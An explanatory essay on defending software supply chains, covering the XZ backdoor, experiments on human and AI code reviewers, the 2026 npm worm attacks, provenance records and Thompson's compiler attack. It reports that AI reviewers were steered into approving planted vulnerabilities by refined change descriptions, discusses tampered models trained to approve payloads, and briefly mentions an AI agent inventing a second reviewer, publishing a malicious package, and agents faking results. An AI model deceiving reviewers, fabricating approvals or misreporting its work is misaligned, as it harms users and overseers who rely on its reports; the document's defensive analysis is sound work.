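Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using a lot of processing power and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was also reporting errors. Freund traced the delay to one slow step in the backdoor's start-up, and he might never have investigated if that step had been faster. He published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).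 By then the backdoor was in test versions of Debian and Fedora but not their stable releases, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

Several checks came close to the attack without stopping it:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Tan had direct access and didn't need it |
| Reading the public source | The payload was in unreadable files and the trigger was missing |
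| Review of an earlier patch that the backdoor relied on | Collin reworked the patch, which was harmless by itself |
| Automated fuzzing | Tan had switched off the feature from that patch in the fuzzing builds |
| Valgrind | It reported errors, and Tan released a "fix" that adjusted the backdoor |

Reviewers had their best chance of catching a different change by ordinary reading. Tan put a subtle typo into a check for Landlock, a Linux security feature, so that the build always treated Landlock as unavailable. The record lists Collin as the committer, so he may have read the change and missed the typo.

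Hardly anyone had a chance to review the XZ backdoor, so it provides little evidence about how well reviewers recognise malicious code. It is much better evidence that a patient attacker can ensure nobody reviews the code.

### What human reviewers find

Experiments with planted flaws measure how well reviewers spot them when reading code. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 developers to review a change with two vulnerabilities. The change exposed sensitive information in a log and protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

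| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 117 | 46% | 62% |

Braz and colleagues say the one-sentence instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure compares odds. Averaged over the two flaws, the share of reviewers who found them rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Most of the 117 reviewers also received a checklist, which made no measurable difference even when it was tailored to these two flaws.

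Both flaws were familiar, undisguised mistakes, so reviewers would probably find fewer disguised ones. But the reviewers were volunteers reading unfamiliar code for an online study, and a maintainer who knows the program might do better. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes a similar experiment in which 45% of 146 developers found the one planted flaw on their own, another 14% found it after a warning that it was there, and 41% never found it.

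To study reviewers who didn't know they were being watched, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers deliberately flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits". Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, write that the patches "partly bypassed" the kernel's review. The researchers sent only a handful, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

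The affair became public in 2021, and kernel developers objected that they had never agreed to be test subjects. The kernel's leaders decided to revert every patch the university had ever submitted, according to *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026). This would presumably have brought back real bugs that many of those patches had fixed.

The objection seems stronger than the researchers' argument for secrecy, because a project's leaders can agree to a test without telling reviewers which patches are part of it, and can make sure that none of those patches reaches a release. The researchers still had a point, because if merely mentioning security more than quadruples what reviewers find, a test announced in advance will overstate how well they usually do.

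### What AI reviewers find in source code

By late 2025, AI was reviewing about one pull request in seven, according to a survey that Alexopoulos and colleagues cite. They gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 fixed files, first with a neutral request and then with a firm statement that the code did not contain that type of vulnerability.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Fixed files flagged | Vulnerable, described as secure | Fixed, described as secure |
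|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |

GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files, but it flagged the fixed files almost as often. Some of the fixed files had other real flaws, so the true false-alarm rates are somewhat lower than the table shows. Even when the models' verdicts were correct, their reasons were often wrong, in 46% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 71% for Haiku.

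The reassuring description made every model miss more vulnerabilities, but it also made every model better at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two grew from under 2 points to over 20. The models seem to have become less likely to flag any file, and the flags they dropped were disproportionately false alarms. This does little to help a project under attack, because the attacker only needs the reviewer to miss the flaw. None of the six models is current, and the newest two held up much better than GPT-4o-mini, so the effect may be a different size in current models.

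Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two working review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, by reintroducing 33 old vulnerabilities into isolated copies of real projects. Standard reassurances in the change descriptions did not get the vulnerabilities past the tools, and sometimes made the tools more likely to flag them. But when the researchers refined the descriptions against a private copy of the reviewer, 32 of the 33 changes were approved. An attacker can practice this way before submitting a change, which the project then has only one chance to catch. Removing the description before the review restored detection in every affected case.

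For *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 new, working attacks in ten real projects, so the six AI auditing systems they tested could not recognise them from past incidents. The systems caught 50 to 60% of the attacks when they examined each pull request separately, but only 16 to 22% when they examined a whole window of changes together. More context evidently doesn't help if most of it is harmless. The detection rate was also 10 to 18 percentage points lower when an attack was part of a change with a plausible purpose.

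An AI reviewer can correctly reject a change without identifying the vulnerability in it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let users of one project reach another project's data because an ownership check was missing. The AI reviewer blocked it, but for an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem and resubmitted the change would leave the vulnerability in place. Across 12 changes with real vulnerabilities, CodeRabbit blocked 10 but correctly explained only 4. PRGuard, the researchers' own tool, correctly explained all 10 that it blocked, although it had an advantage because it had originally found these vulnerabilities.

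On 31 other malicious changes, the two tools blocked nearly the same number, and a version of PRGuard identified 1.38 times as many of the actual flaws. Its lead was largest, at three to one, when the flaw was a missing check. Such flaws are hard to see because the lines that reveal them may be ones the patch doesn't change.

### Compiled programs and behaviour

The XZ backdoor's trigger was missing from the source repository, so a reviewer may have to examine the compiled program that users run. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions and usually discards the names and structure that make it readable. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents with reverse-engineering tools could find backdoors in compiled programs, in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They didn't try hard to disguise the backdoors, and they think a skilled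 person could have spotted them fairly easily.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in that February report, finding 49%. On clean programs, the models reported something that wasn't there 28% of the time. In one failure, Opus 4.6 found the instruction that let an outsider run commands on a network server, but decided it was probably a normal feature without ever checking where the commands came from.

Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists one configuration of GPT-5.2 Codex that found 46% of backdoors with no false alarms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 49% with a 17% false alarm rate. For most projects, the GPT-5.2 Codex configuration would be far more useful. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so its zero false alarm rate is based on few clean programs. The newest model listed is GPT-5.4, and later models that are much better at finding flaws in source code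 may also be better at finding backdoors in machine code.

Another approach is to watch what the program does. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs a ten-minute fuzzing session on the new version. It monitors system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make.

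Lily caught 90% of backdoors in commits and 83% in releases. Its false-alarm rates were 0.2% and 4.3%, low enough that a busy project could investigate each alarm. A release can change millions of lines, but Lily pointed the reviewer to fewer than a dozen. The commit result comes from only 13 backdoored commits, though each went through 20 trials. Kokkonis and colleagues say Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, but XZ isn't one of them. XZ's backdoor activated only inside OpenSSH, so testing the library on its own would probably have shown nothing unusual.

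### When two reviewers count as one

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of planted flaws, as the better systems in *PRWeaver* did. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the flaws get past both. Independence means that a flaw the first reviewer has missed is no harder than average for the second. In general, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate of each reviewer and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 0.4, a correlation of 0.5 gives 28%. A correlation of 1 gives 40%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

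Human reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for most people to spot. In the experiment with 146 developers, 91% of those who never found their flaw had been given the less familiar of two types. If about half the participants got each type, roughly 75% missed the unfamiliar one and 7% missed the familiar one. Two randomly chosen reviewers checking for the same flaw would then both miss it 28% of the time on average, compared with 17% if their misses were independent. They would both miss the unfamiliar flaw 56% of the time.

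The mistakes of two copies of one model should be more closely correlated than those of two people, because the copies have the same weights and learned from the same examples. Their answers vary because models choose words partly at random, so a second run can catch what the first missed by bad luck, but not what the model doesn't understand. Suppose a model always misses 30% of flaws and has a one in seven chance of missing each of the others, which again makes 40% in total. Two copies would both miss about 31%, and ten copies would still miss 30%.

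The model that wrote the patch is an even worse choice to review it. If it misread the program when writing the patch, it will probably repeat the mistake during the review. That may be partly why the models in 1Password's study, which graded their own patches, missed most of the off-by-one errors. A tampered model is worse still, because the review also includes the code that triggered the payload, and its trainer could have trained it to approve the patch.

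Using a model from another company should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent reviews. All six models in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues missed more when the code came with a false assurance, so one misleading description could deceive models from two companies. A project can make the reviews more independent by giving one reviewer the code without the description and having a person read both the code and the description.

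### More changes, fewer minutes

According to Chen and colleagues, GitHub reports that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026, and that developers were merging almost 130 million pull requests a month. Not all of this code is AI-written, and many pull requests are in personal projects that nobody else uses. But spending ten minutes reviewing each pull request would take about 135,000 people working full time. If the number of changes doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each change.

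In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the leak in the log, and those with more interruptions were less likely to find it. The experiment didn't control review time, so the reviewers who took longer may simply have been more conscientious. Time had no clear effect on whether reviewers found the password flaw, which they tended to recognise if they knew about MD5.

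The volume of contributions that language models can produce could also make an attack like the one on XZ easier. Przymus and Durieux warn that models can write the kind of believable small contributions that earned Tan a reputation. Tan spent over two years on one project, whereas a model could build trust in hundreds at once. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, so that no person gains a reputation from them, but this would only work when contributors disclose that they used one.

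### Rules that help

*PRWeaver* gives some support to the old advice that small changes are easier to review, since its AI auditors did far better with one pull request than with a whole window. An attacker can respond by dividing a payload into harmless-looking pieces, but this changed detection by at most five points in those tests, so it seems a minor problem for AI reviewers. Nobody has shown the same for human reviewers, and the patch that Collin reworked for XZ was a harmless-looking piece of a larger attack.

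Requiring two approvals would have forced Tan to show the test files to someone. The rule has to cover maintainers' own changes, including build scripts and files that nobody can read. At *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an industry meeting on supply-chain security, one participant described treating every commit as possibly malicious, and others agreed. The two approvals must also come from two different people. In AISI's test, the Mythos agent invented a second reviewer, and a student's warning prompted doubt. Many small projects don't have a second maintainer and would need money or borrowed staff to follow the rule.

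At least one approval should come from someone who knows that part of the program. The developers who missed the weak password protection most often blamed a lack of knowledge, and an outsider is unlikely to notice a missing check if they didn't know the code needed it. This was difficult at XZ because by 2024 the attacker was one of the two people who knew the code best.

Reviewers should run unknown code only in a sandbox, without passwords or access to other machines. The same applies to automated tests that start before anyone has read the change. After Freund's report, Debian stopped building packages to rebuild its build machines, perhaps because the malware might have escaped from the sandbox there. A sandbox limits the damage during review, but a run with no suspicious behavior is weak evidence that the code is safe. XZ's backdoor was inserted only in certain package builds, and it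 checked for signs of debugging tools when it ran.

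## What provenance checks prove

Reviewing source code protects users only if the program they install comes from that source. Provenance is a record of where software came from and how its makers built it. Package registries now attach these records to many files, with signatures that reveal later changes. In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages whose records passed every cryptographic check.

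### From a finished file to a signed record

If a maintainer signs releases with a private key, anyone who steals the key can sign anything. Many projects now let the service that builds their releases sign them instead. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a project that builds on GitHub can do this in four steps.

1. The build computes a digest, or hash, of the finished package. With SHA-256, a common method, it has 64 characters, and changing one letter in the package gives a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.

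2. The build produces an attestation, a signed statement of facts about the package. It contains the digest, the source repository, the exact version of the source, the builder, and the workflow, a file of instructions for an automated job. GitHub gives the running job a token that identifies its repository and workflow. Sigstore, a free signing service, accepts this token and returns a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal.

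3. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. Entries stay there, so a project can watch the log for releases that it didn't make.

4. The user's computer downloads the package, computes the digest again and compares it with the attestation. It also verifies the signature and the log entry. The user then has to compare the repository and builder in the attestation with the ones they expected.

An ordinary npm installation checks the digest but not the attestation. Checking the attestation takes a separate command, which many people presumably never run.

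### What the levels rule out

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for grading how much a provenance record can prove.

| Build level | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Some mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of the source |
| 2 | A hosted build service and a signed record | Changing the package or the record after the build |
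| 3 | A build service that isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | One build corrupting another, or a build signing a false record |

These protections work only if the user checks the record. A user who required a record from the expected company's repository would have rejected the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI, because Mythos could not have produced such a record.

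In an analysis of the May attack, SLSA (2026) distinguishes the top two levels by whom users trust. At level 2 they trust every developer who can influence the build, and at level 3 they trust the build service, although somebody can still abuse that trust. To reach level 3 on GitHub, a project has to use a shared workflow instead of its own, and whoever controls that workflow could corrupt the builds of every project that uses it.

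SLSA also has separate levels for source code. Records kept under these levels can show whether a change went through the required review, and the highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change.

### The npm attack of May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries that developers download millions of times a week. One of its workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the access rights of TanStack's own repository, before any maintainer had accepted it. The attackers opened a pull request whose code put altered files into a cache of components that later builds reuse.

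On 11 May an ordinary change to TanStack's code started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files. The attackers' code took the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages published in about six minutes. The malware stole passwords and access tokens from the machines that installed it and used those credentials to infect other projects' packages. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

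The primary accounts agree that nobody forged TanStack's provenance records from outside. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports TanStack's statement that the attackers had stolen no npm tokens and had not compromised the publishing workflow. The project's security advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the packages went out through TanStack's genuine publishing link between GitHub and npm. Kurmi's *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) reproduces the record of one malicious version, which lists TanStack's real repository, main branch and release workflow, and the number of a real workflow run.

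Anyone reading the record would still have thought that TanStack's release process had made the packages, when the attackers' code had made them on the same machine. Tests had failed in that run, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, and the attackers' code published the packages instead. Kurmi compares a malicious version of one package with an earlier clean one. The download had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes and contained a large script that TanStack's packaging settings would have left out.

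A second wave on 19 May began with a stolen maintainer account. Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026) counts 637 malicious versions of 323 packages, many of them for drawing charts. When the malware ran on an automated build machine with access to an identity token, it could get a genuine certificate, which Microsoft (2026) confusingly calls "provenance forgery". The security company Endor Labs explains in The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that the certificate identified that machine, whose owner had not authorised the release. If the machine belonged to a different project, checking the certificate against the expected repository could have exposed the attack, but the malicious TanStack packages would have passed this check.

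The 637 versions also include malicious packages without valid provenance records. According to Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack*, only some of the packages from 19 May had valid records. The best-documented count is TanStack's 84.

Kurmi and Snyk describe the records as SLSA level 3, which would mean that the highest build level had failed. SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it is right about the definition, because under level 3 a build must be unable to poison another build's cache or reach the signing credentials. Its claim that a level 3 service would have prevented this attack is therefore true almost by definition. The claim doesn't show how many services that advertise level 3 actually keep builds apart.

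Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, which was a simpler warning sign. An alert for packages published from failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes, although an attacker who knew about the alert could try to make the run succeed.

### Accurate records, malicious source

Later attackers didn't need to interfere with a build. In June, according to Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that in September an attacker with a maintainer's access changed the release workflow of a small package called dforge-mcp and published malware through it. The provenance records were valid in both cases. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that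 they were also valid when a worm began spreading from the caching library keyv in August.

Researchers at Bloom Security found another way to take over npm packages, described in Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). When a maintainer authorised a repository to publish a package, npm stored the repository's name but didn't check its permanent ID. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package. Bloom demonstrated this on its own package and found more than 1,500 others exposed. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

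| Case | What the attacker controlled | Source in the record | A check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Code inside a genuine build | The real project | Isolated builds, or an alert for failed runs |
| Red Hat, June | An employee's account | The real project | Proof that the change had gone through review |
| dforge-mcp, September | A maintainer's access | The attacker's change in the real project | The same proof of review |
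| Bloom's demonstration | An abandoned repository name | The researchers' repository under the old name | The repository's permanent number |

CloudSEK, the security company that investigated the September case, concluded, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

### When a maintainer accepts a malicious patch

Suppose a model writes a working fix that also contains a hidden payload, and two maintainers approve it. The project then builds and releases the new version normally, and every later provenance check passes.

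| Check | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The download matches the digest | Pass | Nobody altered the package after the build |
| The signature and log entry are valid | Pass | The project released it |
| The repository and builder are the expected ones | Pass | The payload is in the real repository |
| SLSA build level 3 | Pass | Nobody interfered with the build |
| Two people approved the change | Pass | They did, but they missed the payload |
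| An independent rebuild gives the same package | Pass | The rebuild starts from the same source |

The checks are still useful against an attacker who submits such a patch. If they close the other routes, the attacker has to put the payload in public source code, where reviewers have some chance of finding it. The XZ attacker avoided that review by hiding the trigger in the release archive. Provenance also helps after someone discovers the payload, because the project can use it to identify the change that introduced the payload and every release built from that change.

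### A record of who wrote it

None of these records shows whether a person or a model wrote the patch. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to declare the use of an AI coding assistant in an "Assisted-by" line in the description of the change, with the model's name and version. A human must add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and must take responsibility for reviewing it.

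If someone later found that a model had a backdoor, the declaration could help maintainers find patches written with that model and examine those first. They could also compare error rates between models, or between AI-assisted and other changes. The declaration also makes responsibility clearer, since a named person can't blame the model for code they agreed to check.

But the line is just text, and the contributor can leave it out. Someone who secretly uses a model to plant malware is unlikely to disclose it, and honest contributors sometimes forget to. SLSA's analysis of the npm attack ends with a note that Claude helped write it. Readers can't verify that note or tell which other accounts of the attack had similar help.

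Authorship records can also be false, because Git, the system that records changes, accepts any author name unless the project requires signatures. The malware in the TanStack attack stored stolen data on GitHub under an author name that suggested Claude had made the changes. A week later, the attackers made a malicious change appear to come from a real maintainer of the charting libraries.

A log of the model's work would be harder to fake and more informative. It could contain the model's version, the prompt, the files the model read, the commands it ran and a digest of the finished patch, with a signature from the company that ran the model. This would help an investigator find out how a payload got into the patch. A log the agent could edit would be much less reliable, since OpenAI's agents sometimes faked their results.

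Even a complete log proves only that a model produced a certain text. A contributor can change that text before submitting it, or copy it into a new file and discard the log. If a project required logs for AI-written code, contributors could say they wrote it by hand. Requiring them to prove it would be impractical and rather hostile to volunteers. Prompts may also contain a company's private code, which it won't want to publish with every patch.

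An authorship record can therefore help to investigate contributors who keep one, but a missing record is weak evidence that no model was involved.

### Thompson's compiler

Checking the source code also doesn't help if the compiler, the tool that turns it into a program, is malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to make a compiler malicious in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His target was the C compiler, which was itself written in C, so programmers compiled each new version with the previous one.

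Thompson built up the attack in three stages.

1. He showed that a program can print an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any extra code along when it copies itself.

2. He showed that a compiler can know something that no longer appears in its source. C programmers write "\v" for a control character whose number is 11. To teach the compiler this symbol, someone first writes the number 11 into its source and compiles it. The new compiler understands "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v" itself. The number is gone from the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

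3. He made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password while compiling it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. So he added a second trick, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both tricks into the new version. After compiling this once, he could delete both from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler would then be clean, but the login program would still accept the secret password. Recompiling everything from clean source wouldn't help, because the old compiler would put both tricks back. An attestation for the login program would correctly identify its source and builder.

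### Wheeler's comparison

David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, fully sets out his method for exposing such a compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler from a different origin, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden malicious code, the final file should match it bit for bit.

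In the example below, invented four-character digests stand for whole files. The source is the same clean code in both columns.

| Step | Honest compiler | Compiler with Thompson's backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Take the digest of the suspect compiler | 7c1e | b920 |
| Compile the source with the suspect compiler | 7c1e | b920 |
| Compile the source with the second compiler | 44d3 | 44d3 |
| Compile the source again with the 44d3 file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
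| Compare the last file with the suspect compiler | Identical | Different |

Compiling the source with the suspect compiler doesn't reveal the backdoor, because a backdoored compiler also reproduces itself. The 44d3 file differs from 7c1e because the second compiler generates different machine instructions, but both files behave as the clean source specifies. So when the 44d3 file compiles that source, it should generate the same instructions as a version of the suspect compiler without the backdoor would. The backdoored file, b920, doesn't match because it contains code that isn't in the source.

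The second compiler can have bugs and even its own backdoors, as long as they don't affect how it compiles this particular source. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, which gets harder when the tester can choose from several.

Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second compiler, and the files matched. He also used it on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and it exposed the corruption.

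A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source, because a backdoor written there openly would appear in both files.

### Building the same file twice

Wheeler's comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source in the same way always gives the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible by default because they insert the current time, the name of a folder or a list of files in whatever order the machine returned them. A malicious change can go unnoticed among these harmless differences.

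Once a project has made its builds reproducible, people who don't trust its build server can build the program on their own machines and compare the results. This should catch malware like SUNBURST, which attackers inserted during the build. It would also have exposed the TanStack packages, since a clean build would not have contained the extra script. SLSA recommends such independent rebuilders, and notes that a user can also install the rebuilt package instead of the original. That protects the user even if nobody notices the mismatch in time.

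The rebuilders have to use independent machines and take the source from the right place. If everyone had rebuilt XZ from the same release archive, they would all have produced the same backdoored library. They could also all use the same malicious compiler, the problem Wheeler's method addresses.

### Why two models can't be compared this way

Comparing a model's patch with one written by a different model is a poor check, because two honest models will usually write different patches. To stop a program from reading past a 64-byte block, one might check that the position is "less than 64" and another that it is "at most 63", and both would be correct.

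A compiler can be tested by comparing files because its source and settings determine exactly what it should produce. A bug report doesn't determine the exact text of a patch, so a project that treated every difference between two models' patches as suspicious would investigate almost every patch.

A model can sometimes reproduce its patch exactly if the tester has its weights and controls the random choices and the hardware. This would help confirm which model wrote the patch, or whether somebody changed it afterwards. But a tampered model would also reproduce its backdoor, like the compiler with the digest b920.

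Comparing how the two patched programs behave is more useful than comparing the text of the patches, but as with other testing, a hidden branch may never run.

Retraining a model to see whether the weights match is not a practical alternative. Developers of large models rarely publish all their training data, and processors can add numbers in different orders, causing small rounding differences that eventually lead to different weights. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from that data, not whether the data contained poisoned examples.

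### Waiting before an update

Someone who can't tell whether a release is safe can wait for others to examine it. Dependabot, GitHub's service for keeping packages up to date, now waits by default until a release is three days old before proposing an ordinary update. Snyk suggests holding new packages for seven days.

Even a three-day wait before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid several recent attacks. traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of TanStack's account, says an outside researcher spotted the attack within 20 minutes. Researchers noticed the wave of 19 May about 40 minutes after the first malicious release, and the malicious version of dforge-mcp was the latest release for only 36 minutes. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour.

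These attacks were relatively easy to notice, so waiting looks more effective than it would against a patient attacker. The XZ backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, and SUNBURST for months. A payload that activates only for one organisation could easily stay hidden longer than any reasonable delay. Waiting also helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. Security companies do this routinely, although one of them fell victim to Mythos 5's package while doing so.

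Dependabot proposes security updates immediately because waiting is risky when an update fixes a known vulnerability. That seems right for most updates, but a malicious AI-written patch that also fixes a real vulnerability skips the wait too, and people have an urgent reason to install it before anyone has examined it closely.

Coding agents make it harder to rely on people's habits to enforce a delay before installing new releases. Bloom estimates, from data on dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and almost 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. A company can instead make agents download packages from an internal store that rejects new releases, so the delay doesn't depend on agents following instructions.

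### Limiting what a program can do

Limited permissions can reduce the damage from a malicious release that gets through. Many npm packages run scripts during installation, and Microsoft and Snyk recommend switching these off. That would have stopped the malware of 19 May from running at installation, but not the malware in dforge-mcp, which ran when someone started the program.

Build systems also need to limit which jobs can get publishing credentials. TanStack's release workflow could request them while running tests, so malicious test code could use them. A safer design runs the tests on a separate machine and gives only the publishing job access to the credentials. The publishing job must also not load files that the test job could have altered.

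A desktop program that converts images doesn't need to read passwords or connect to the internet. If the operating system prevents both, malware in an update to that program can do much less. This protection is weaker for programs that need extensive access. A login program decides who gets in, so a backdoor like Thompson's needs no permissions beyond those the program already has. The same applies to a malicious patch to an operating system's kernel, which enforces the limits on other programs.

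### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this a legal duty for companies that sell software, or devices containing it, in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Companies will then have to take care in choosing outside components (including open-source ones), keep a list of the main components in each product, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

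The Act largely exempts volunteers who don't make money from their software. Instead, a company that builds a volunteer's library into a product will be responsible for the product's security, even if a model wrote the latest patch and the volunteer didn't mention it. The Act doesn't require companies to find out whether a model wrote a component, nor does it require SLSA records. Where appropriate, it also requires products to install security updates automatically by default and let users postpone them. This should get known flaws fixed sooner, but a malicious patch in such an update would reach most users before they considered postponing it.
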